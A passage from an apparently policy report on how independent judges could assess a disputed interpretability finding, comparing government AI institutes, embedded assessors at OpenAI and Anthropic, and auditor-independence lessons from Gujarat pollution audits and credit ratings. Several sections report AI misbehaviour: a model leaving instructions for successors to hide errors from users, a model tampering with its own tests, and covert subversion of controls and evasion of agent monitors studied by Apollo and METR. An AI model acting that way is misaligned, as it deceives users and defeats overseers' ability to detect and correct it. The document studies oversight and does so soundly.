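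The Act's requirements for panel members are close to those one would set for an independent judge. Each expert must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must not seek or take instructions from anyone. Each must also publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

Some ties in Northfield's case would still be hard to classify. The requirement covers providers but doesn't mention donors who own shares in them, so a professor with a large foundation grant could qualify. Evaluators who charge developers for tests, as Apollo Research does, are harder to classify. One of the appointees, Charlotte Stix, has worked there. The Commission should publish its reasons for accepting such a tie alongside the declaration.

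The Commission also had to spread the seats across countries. Every member state gets at least one expert and no country more than three, and at least 80% must come from the EU and a few closely associated countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. That leaves at most 12 of the 60 seats for people from elsewhere, including the United States and the UK, where most of the best-known interpretability groups are.

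According to the University of Cambridge, five of the appointees have current or past ties to a Cambridge research centre: Stix, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. Several are better known for work on evaluation or governance than for studying activations. Tech Jack Solutions also names Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit whose research includes interpretability.

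The Commission asked for expertise in areas such as model evaluation and risk assessment, so a panel of 60 may include only a handful of people who have trained a probe. If six know the disputed methods and 20% of those six could start within weeks, the Commission would have about one judge. The 20% is the estimate used for academics, and it seems fair here because panel members also have other jobs.

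The AI Office could hire its own specialists, but its recruitment rules make this difficult. It hires many technical staff as contract agents, on fixed-term contracts and a Commission-wide pay scale. They normally have to be citizens of a member state, so an American professor who can sit on the scientific panel would usually be ineligible for a staff job helping it.

### What an EU alert can lead to

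The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand information from the company. If that isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, and it may appoint independent experts from the panel or elsewhere to do so.

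Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northfield has a turnover of €10 billion, a refusal could cost it €300 million. Neither AISI nor CAISSI can impose a similar penalty.

The powers are less certain to reach Northfield's activations in time. The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through its programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. A judge could argue that this covers activations, but the text doesn't name them, and Northfield could challenge her reading in court. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. Northfield's dispute is about whether to release the model, so the Commission would probably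 have to wait until that was decided.

The panel would also need to hear about the dispute. If Northfield kept the probe's result to itself, nobody outside would have a reason to send an alert. The Commission decides whether to act on an alert, so it could choose not to, for example to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. Although the panel's members aren't allowed to take instructions, they can't make the Commission follow their advice.

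### Pay, budgets and powers compared

| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI | EU: AI Office and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability staff | A small team; nine authors on its 2025 update | None publicly known | A few panel members, probably |
| Pay | Below industry | Below industry | Below industry |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, from the AP's ratio | $10 million to $15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
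| Access to closed models | Often before release; no known white-box access | Before release, by agreement; no known white-box access | Can request access by law, probably only after release |
| Power to compel access | None | None of its own | Yes, with fines |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes regularly | Has largely stopped publishing | Commission decides what follows an alert |

AISI has advertised research jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The top of that range is about $190,000, close to the maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale. Anthropic has advertised jobs for interpretability researchers with salaries starting above $300,000. AISI has still attracted strong technical staff, so some people will accept lower pay for the work.

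Closing the pay gap for a single case is cheap. Raising three AISI researchers' annual salaries from $190,000 to $315,000 for two months would cost about $60,000. The gap matters more for retaining people who could double their salaries at a developer.

All three bodies could afford the case itself. If it cost between $300,000 and $600,000, like a limited audit, it would take 3% to 6% of CAISSI's $10 million and less than 1% of AISI's budget. However, CAISSI doesn't employ the judges it would need.

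### Which body could supply a panel now

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) offers a way to choose among such bodies. It uses nine criteria in two steps to identify which organisations are capable of developing an evaluation and which are suitable. The difficulties it highlights include the skill and information an evaluation requires and the conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model. Judging a finding differs from developing a test, but it raises the same difficulties.

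Northfield is easily the most capable of judging its own probe, since it has the weights, the records and the staff, but it is also the least suitable. AISI has the skill and no commercial stake in the result, but it would need Northfield to provide the information. The AI Office is suitable and can demand information, but it would have to find most of the skill elsewhere. CAISSI may get the information, but it has shown no skill in interpretability, and its ties to the White House make it hard to call suitable.

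Collaboration between a government and contractors fits this task best of the four arrangements that Thurnherr and colleagues compare. A public body would arrange the judges' access and publish their verdict, and outside specialists would do many of the experiments. The other three arrangements are development by a government alone, by third parties with grants, and by the AI company itself.

Judges paid by the government lack the most obvious reason to favour Northfield, but they can have others. AISI depends on access from Northfield, much as some evaluators depend on free credits. If Northfield withdrew that access, AISI's staff would still get their salaries, so each of them is under less pressure than an evaluator whose employer might close. Political pressure is harder to screen for, because a minister's preference doesn't appear on a declaration of interests and can change after an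 election. It also affects every judge from the same institute at once.

AISI could probably supply two or three judges within weeks if Northfield agreed to let them in. The arrangement would need a written promise of white-box access until the end of the case and a rule letting the judges publish without a minister's approval. If AISI had already tested the model and found nothing wrong, judges from its testing team should recuse themselves, because a verdict of concealment would suggest that they had missed something. AISI should also fill no more than two of the five seats, so that pressure from one government couldn't decide the vote.

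The EU couldn't put together a specialist panel that quickly from its own experts. But the Commission can appoint people from outside the scientific panel, so it could screen about 20 interpretability researchers in advance, including some from the United States and the UK. It would also need to state that its right of access includes activations. Even then, its judges would be most useful for disputes about models already on sale.

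CAISI couldn't supply a panel of judges now. It would need a permanent director, several interpretability researchers and a guarantee that it could publish findings about American companies. Raising its budget to $100 million would help it hire the researchers, but Congress would also have to protect the director from being fired over an unwelcome verdict.

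## The terms outside assessors accepted inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The British institute could lend Northfield's panel two or three judges, but only if Northfield let them in. Private evaluators also need the developer's permission. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit some of them as embedded assessors, whose staff work inside the company and use some of its internal systems. These agreements are the best available evidence of how much independence a judge can keep when the developer controls access. METR got fairly good terms at Anthropic. The four organisations that signed with OpenAI got less favourable terms, and Goodfire, the one that specialises in interpretability, took on a role that looks more like assisting the company than judging it.

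### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

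Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. That comparison overstates the assessors' independence, because a bank doesn't choose its inspectors.

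The terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, CNA reports.

Redactions limited to narrow categories can still remove a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, but METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing.

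### Faculty's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, raises harder questions about money because Anthropic pays for the work. The work, announced in September, includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended. The plan was to give Faculty's staff employee-like access, but by mid-October Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

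Anthropic has said it would prefer such work to be paid for with pooled or public money. Until that money is available, a developer that refused to pay would get only evaluators that can afford to work for free. That is a decent reason to pay Faculty, but it doesn't make Faculty independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. If a fee counts as funding, Faculty doesn't qualify, though Anthropic presumably means grants and investments.

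Accenture's separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools may matter more than the fee Anthropic pays Faculty. Suppose, hypothetically, that the fee is $3 million a year and Accenture earns $60 million a year from helping businesses adopt Claude. A harsh report might cost Accenture the fee, but it might also deter those businesses, and Accenture could then lose up to 20 times as much. Faculty's managers would notice this without any threat from Anthropic.

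Accenture has a reason to want faults found, since its clients will blame it if a model it recommended misbehaves. But it can satisfy those clients by reporting faults to Anthropic privately and getting them fixed, and it gains much less from publishing them. A screener should therefore ask for the size of both contracts, and whether anyone who works on the assessments earns a bonus linked to Accenture's sales of Anthropic products.

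### What OpenAI's four assessors agreed to

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes much of OpenAI's announcement, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports who gets paid. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

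| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly resist control, and would OpenAI notice? | What goes wrong inside models during training? | What did OpenAI miss in its largest reinforcement learning run, and do its monitors work? | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? |
| Staff and length | Six people, four months | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; another study planned for 2027 |
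| Access | Code, data and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | "Deep access", including signals from inside models as they train | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Approved models and safety documents |
| Payment | Fee | Fee | No fee; may accept credits | No fee; may accept credits |
| Employees it can talk to | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Unclear | Those OpenAI approves |
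| Publication | Two reports, with limits on the evidence | Some findings as the work proceeds | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction |

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often also approves each member of the assessor's team. This approval could be an ordinary security check, but it would also let the company reject a researcher it expected to be difficult.

No public account of the agreements mentions a neutral person who could settle an argument over a redaction. The closest substitute is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Infobae, the committee can read the full reports and talk to the assessors directly. That gives an unhappy assessor someone senior to complain to, but the committee can hardly count as neutral because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

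Apollo has explained its terms in the most detail. Its researchers will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that tough tests don't bring it out, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI has reason to want these claims tested, because during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

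OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would struggle to prove a breach, since an embarrassing training log can easily also contain a trade secret. Yet training records can change what a test result means. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of the research group Palisade, who gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown. Only the training data and logs would show whether the developer had trained it to pass that test.

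The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Suppose an engineer who isn't on OpenAI's list tells Apollo that her team restarted a training run after a model tampered with its own tests. If this is confidential, Apollo has to end the conversation and go through OpenAI. It can then publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, though readers may not learn what was left out.

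Apollo argued that assessors should be able to share their results with a suitable outside audience even when the developer objects, TecnoAndroid reports. It didn't get this, but it signed anyway and called the pilot an ambitious first step.

METR has more freedom over method than Apollo, since it chooses what to look for and which experiments to try, but its first assessment covers only one reinforcement learning run. In October, METR had proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed assessment is narrower than METR's proposal. The scope of METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, was still under discussion.

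A study Transluce plans for 2027 would examine how OpenAI uses its safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This study comes closest to the decision at stake in Northfield's case.

### Whether Goodfire is judging or assisting

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's interpretability platform to watch OpenAI's models as they train, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help correct it. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* describes the focus as "model forensics", which means analysing a model's internal computations to catch known risks and odd behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss. This goes further inside a closed model than any work the UK institute has made public.

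According to OpenAI's announcement, the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is mostly right. Goodfire's job is to help OpenAI improve a training run, not to judge whether the evidence supports a disputed claim, and it can succeed without giving anyone outside a verdict. If Goodfire's researchers find a feature that seems to track deception, the natural next step is to tell OpenAI's engineers, who may change the training.

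The work may still do more for safety than a verdict would, because it can help fix faults before the model is finished.

But the same work will make Goodfire a poor judge of the models it has helped with. If its researchers cleared a training run and somebody later claimed that the resulting model hides its mistakes, a Goodfire judge who agreed would be admitting that her colleagues had missed it. If the evidence came from Goodfire's own platform, she would also be judging her employer's product. Financial auditors can't audit accounts they helped to prepare, and a similar rule would exclude Goodfire from disputes about any OpenAI model whose training it had monitored. It could still judge a finding at Google DeepMind, where the main possible conflicts of interest would be its ties to OpenAI and its $1 million investment from Anthropic.

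Goodfire refused to sell itself to OpenAI. OpenAI approached the company several times over the summer, while investigating its own models' misbehaviour, and Altman took part in the discussions, according to IT之家, which relays The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. That plan gives Goodfire strong incentives to avoid both looking like OpenAI's property and gaining a reputation for embarrassing its customers.

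Goodfire could make the arrangement more like judging, without exposing OpenAI's secrets, by publishing at the end of each run how many warnings it raised, how many OpenAI's researchers confirmed and how many led to a change in training. If it raised 40 warnings, OpenAI confirmed 25 and only two led to a change, outsiders could ask why so few did. Someone other than Goodfire should check a sample of the unconfirmed warnings, because OpenAI could otherwise make its record look better by confirming fewer.

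### Less access than an employee

In September, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics mainly complain that the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

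OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish best practices. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The claim about standards is true in a narrow sense, because AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general and wasn't written for people who spend four months inside a company. But METR published its proposal on 14 October, and Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day, so OpenAI had a detailed proposal and a working example a month before it signed. All four agreements give less than Altman had promised, and the lack of a standard explains only the differences between them.

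OpenAI's better defence is that most assessments don't need everything an employee can see. Slack contains salary disputes, customers' problems and plans for unreleased products, and an assessor checking a set of alignment tests can do without most of that. This defence works for Transluce's question but less well for METR's, because METR is looking for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and nobody can say beforehand which messages would be relevant.

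Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to accept credible assessors, but he says it breaks Altman's promise. He notes that the announcement presents the agreements as part of OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord and does not mention the promise. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

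### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni wrote that the company said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports all three accounts. Wang says she opened a sensitive message by mistake, through access she had already asked the company to remove.

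The dismissals followed a leak investigation, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information had published design details of OpenAI's Astra model. Security staff later asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information.

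OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a 9 October statement by OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The company told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

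Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and messages that have disappeared can't be used to clear anyone. But the damage for an assessor may be much the same whoever is right. Korbak said that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, but some employees have probably become more careful after seeing the company's main contact for outside investigators lose his job.

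An approved list of contacts could help here, because employees on the list know they may talk. The others now have a stronger reason to keep quiet. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff deal with auditors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the open letter also asked OpenAI for changes to safety auditing and open discussion, which the company says it supports. A useful rule would bar OpenAI from disciplining anyone over a conversation with an assessor until somebody outside the company has reviewed the case.

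### Who has the bargaining power

An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but refusing usually hurts the evaluator more than the developer. SecureBio, for example, got only four days to test Astra. If it had refused, OpenAI could still have released the model on schedule with one fewer outside test, while SecureBio would have lost its only chance to examine the model before the public did. Accepting the four days and disclosing that its time had been cut was probably its best choice.

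SecureBio is also in a weak position at Anthropic. It is in the lowest of the company's three tiers, so it needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio is therefore reviewing Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier, though this may be a sensible way for a company to build trust with a newcomer.

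METR has more bargaining power, partly because it doesn't need a fee and its Hugging Face report made it famous. Even so, while Anthropic gave it employee-like access in October, OpenAI gave it only samples from a single training run in November. Since the evaluator was the same, most of the difference probably comes from what each developer was willing to give. OpenAI may also have been cautious because METR had by then hired Greenblatt.

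These limits haven't stopped assessors from publishing bad news. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported on 22 October. OpenAI redacted some of the findings, but it let METR publish the report and reached a preliminary agreement with METR on another test of its monitors. The November agreements will take longer to judge. Apollo gave no start date, and even if its team had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027.

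### The terms that matter most for Northfield

A judge in Northfield's dispute would do best to start from METR's terms at Anthropic, but she would also need to see the model's architecture. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, which may not matter much when it reviews a risk report. Northfield's judge, however, has to read activations and suppress features, so she needs to know where in the model she is working.

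OpenAI's Astra shows how an unfamiliar design could mislead a judge. In an ordinary language model, information passes through each layer once before the model produces the next token. Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers at least twice, as Understanding AI explains. If Northfield's model worked this way, a single layer would produce two sets of activations for each token, and a probe trained on the first set might give meaningless results on the second. A judge who didn't know about the loop could read the wrong set and mistake the finding for an artefact. Northfield should therefore tell her how the model works and forbid her to publish the details. If it won't show her the code, it could use software like NDIF's, which would let her read and change activations at named points.

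She also needs the right to publish her evidence along with her conclusion. Suppose she runs control tests that give the model nothing to hide, and the probe still scores high on 27% of them. Because that is close to the 30% in the disputed tests, it would be her main evidence for an artefact. Under Apollo's terms, the developer can ask to remove this evidence if it counts as confidential. If it were removed, readers would see only her opinion that the probe responds to secrecy as a topic. The 27% figure wouldn't help a rival build anything, so the contract should specify in advance that Northfield can't redact such results.

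Northfield also shouldn't choose whom the judge interviews. Suppose twelve employees worked on the finding and three have doubts they haven't told their managers about. Four names picked at random would leave out all three about a quarter of the time, and a manager who wanted a particular verdict could leave them out every time. The judge should be able to interview anyone who worked on the probe, the feature or the tests, without a manager in the room. METR's October proposal asked developers for private interviews of this kind.

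The contract should also let her follow the evidence beyond what Northfield first agreed to let her examine. Northfield might agree to let her examine the probe but not the feature, and her control tests could then show that the probe is unreliable while the feature still looks sound. If she needed permission to examine the feature, Northfield could refuse and still use the feature to justify a release. If the contract guaranteed those rights, a fixed fee paid in advance, regardless of her findings, would worry a sensible reader much less than a free assessment in which Northfield chose the questions, the contacts and the evidence.

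## Appointing and paying judges without the developer's choice

A fixed fee prevents Northfield from paying more for the verdict it wants, but Northfield can still decide whether to hire the judge again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose a judge earns $100,000 a case and hopes for one case a year from Northfield over the next five years. If she has an 80% chance of getting each job after finding an artefact, but a 30% chance after finding concealment, then finding concealment costs her $250,000 on average, more than twice her fee for a case. An evaluator that works for free can likewise lose access to future models if the developer dislikes its verdict.

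The choice of judge matters even if the judge never thinks about her next job. Researchers publish their opinions of probes, so Northfield knows roughly who distrusts probes. If four of ten qualified candidates do, a random draw would pick one of them 40% of the time, while Northfield could pick one every time. She might be completely honest, but readers would learn little from her verdict because Northfield could have predicted it.

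So someone other than Northfield should choose the judge and pay her. The best evidence that this makes a difference comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Farmers had sued the state for failing to stop waste dumping in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

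The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, should have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

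Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

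In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

The back-checks showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under it met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

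Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network Duflo and her co-authors belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the 0.21 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The evidence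 that auditors became more honest is much stronger than the evidence for cleaner air and water.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They can't tell which part of the system contributed most, because they tested all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised.

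The uncertainty matters because Gujarat adopted only some of the parts. In January 2015 the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees statewide, but by 2019 it still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks, 3ie reports. Duflo and colleagues had expected the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The experiment can't show how well Gujarat's version works.

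### What carries over to interpretability

Northfield is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory before the reform. It can choose and pay its judge, it wants a particular result, and the judge may want more work. The finding that the same firms behaved differently under the two systems probably applies here too, because the incentives involved have little to do with pollution.

The back-checks transfer least well to interpretability evidence. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and find out within days whether an auditor lied. At Northfield, a second judge could rerun the first judge's code on the saved weights. This would catch invented numbers, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but it wouldn't show whether "withholding information" was the right label for the feature. Two honest judges might disagree about the label, and paying them a bonus for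 agreeing would reward whoever was better at guessing the common opinion.

A shortage of judges is a bigger obstacle to repeating whole cases than money. If a case costs between $300,000 and $600,000, giving one in five to a second panel would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost. But a second panel of three would need three more judges, and only about five may be available in all.

A better substitute is to test judges on cases where the appointing body already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The practice case suggested for academics, which uses deceptive and harmless models, already works this way.

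The body would need a fair number of these models. Suppose a good judge is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60%. If each judges five models and needs at least four correct answers to pass, the good judge passes 92% of the time and the poor one 34%. With 20 models and a pass mark of 16, the good judge passes 96% of the time and the poor one only 5%. The test might still be too easy, because concealment deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than concealment that arises by accident.

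Random assignment also works less well in a small field. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions. If a body draws three judges from a pool of only five, Northfield can guess most of the panel in advance and befriend all five.

The regulator in Gujarat also had power over the plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity at about 10% of them. Northfield can refuse to admit a judge it didn't choose, unless a law or an earlier contract prevents it. A body without such a law or contract would have to rely on publicity.

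Finally, an interpretability judge needs time to learn a developer's tools. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor has to learn a client's books. A body could draw a panel for each developer every two years, so the judges would already know Northfield's systems when a dispute began. But they'd also get to know Northfield's staff, so the term shouldn't be much longer than two years.

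### Who pays and who chooses

A levy is the most direct way to stop each developer from paying its own judge. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie compare the fund to the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

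A contribution of $10 million would pay for at least 16 cases like Northfield's, so the fund should have plenty of money for disputes. But a company might threaten to stop contributing after a verdict it disliked. This would be more likely if the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, started the fund, as Koivula and Tlaie want. A levy set by law would be safer, though companies could still lobby to reduce it.

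The fund must also choose the judges, because Northfield could still look for a lenient one if it picked the judge and sent the fund the bill. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about paying auditors from a pool without assigning them to firms.

Governments could pay from taxes instead. Developers would then have no contributions to withhold, but ministers could cut the budget or put pressure on whoever makes the appointments. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, wants governments or civil society groups to hire evaluators because many evaluators share funders with organisations that campaign for compulsory evaluations, which lets opponents argue that the campaigners are creating work for their allies. If governments did the hiring, evaluators and campaigners would still share funders, but the people who demand evaluations would be separate from the people who sell them.

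### Choosing by lot or by agreement

Whoever pays, the body could draw judges by lot from a roster of screened candidates. Northfield then couldn't promise a judge more work, because it wouldn't control the next draw. A developer might instead try to keep its critics off the roster, or object to every judge drawn until it got one it liked. The body should rule on objections itself and limit how many each side can make without giving a reason.

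To draw three judges, the body needs more than three eligible people to be free. Suppose it wants six. If retainers make 40% of the roster available, and ties to the developer in the dispute rule out a third of those, the roster needs 33 people to give a 90% chance that at least six are free and eligible. That is more than the estimated 24 outsiders with frontier experience, but it is feasible if people who have worked only on open-weight models can join.

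Commercial arbitration uses a method that needs fewer people. Each side names one judge, and the two judges or an outside institution choose a neutral chair. The judges the sides named have a reason to look for faults in each other's experiments, and the losing side finds it harder to complain that nobody on the panel understood its case.

Arbitrators appointed by one side may also act as its advocates. In a 2010 study of about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and states, Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, found 34 dissenting opinions, nearly all by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. This suggests that the chair often decides the case, but it doesn't prove bias, since each side picks someone who already shares its view of the law.

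The second side in Northfield's dispute isn't obvious, because both teams work for Northfield and their managers want to release the model. If the interpretability team named a judge, its managers might influence the choice. A regulator or another public body should therefore name the second judge after hearing from that team in private.

The body could still draw the chair by lot. Under the same assumptions, it would need a list of 14 people to have a 90% chance that at least two eligible people are available. Filling that list looks possible with the people who already exist.

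### Licensed judges and the lesson of credit ratings

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a government licenses to check AI companies against set safety criteria. Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, introduced the idea in June 2025. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

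IVOs have an advantage over a roster because they can employ judges full time, so a case doesn't have to wait for a university term to end. But if a developer can choose which licensed IVO to pay, IVOs still have a reason to rubber-stamp its evidence.

Credit-rating agencies show what can go wrong. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower (the issuer) usually pays for the rating. US regulators officially recognized certain agencies in 1975 and used their ratings in rules about what banks and funds could hold. A good rating therefore informed investors and also had legal value. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed.

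Who pays a credit rating agency seems to affect its ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during those years, and that the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Strobl and Xia, in which the ratings of an issuer-paid agency differed more from those of an investor-paid agency when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

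Licensing more IVOs might not help. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a third credit rating agency, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As competition increased, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. An agency with few rivals can more easily refuse a client's wishes, though a monopoly would have its own problems.

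Congress has considered assigning credit rating agencies at random. In 2010 the Senate supported Al Franken's proposal for a board that would assign agencies to new structured securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest two safeguards that would also help with IVOs. One is standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for an auditor who will accept less access. The other is an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that has overseen US company auditors since 2002. These safeguards would work better against careless or dishonest IVOs than against an honest IVO that consistently gives developers the benefit of the doubt, because an overseer would have trouble proving any single verdict wrong. Assigning IVOs to developers at random would address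 that leniency more directly.

| Arrangement | Who can still exert pressure | Qualified people needed |
|---|---|---|
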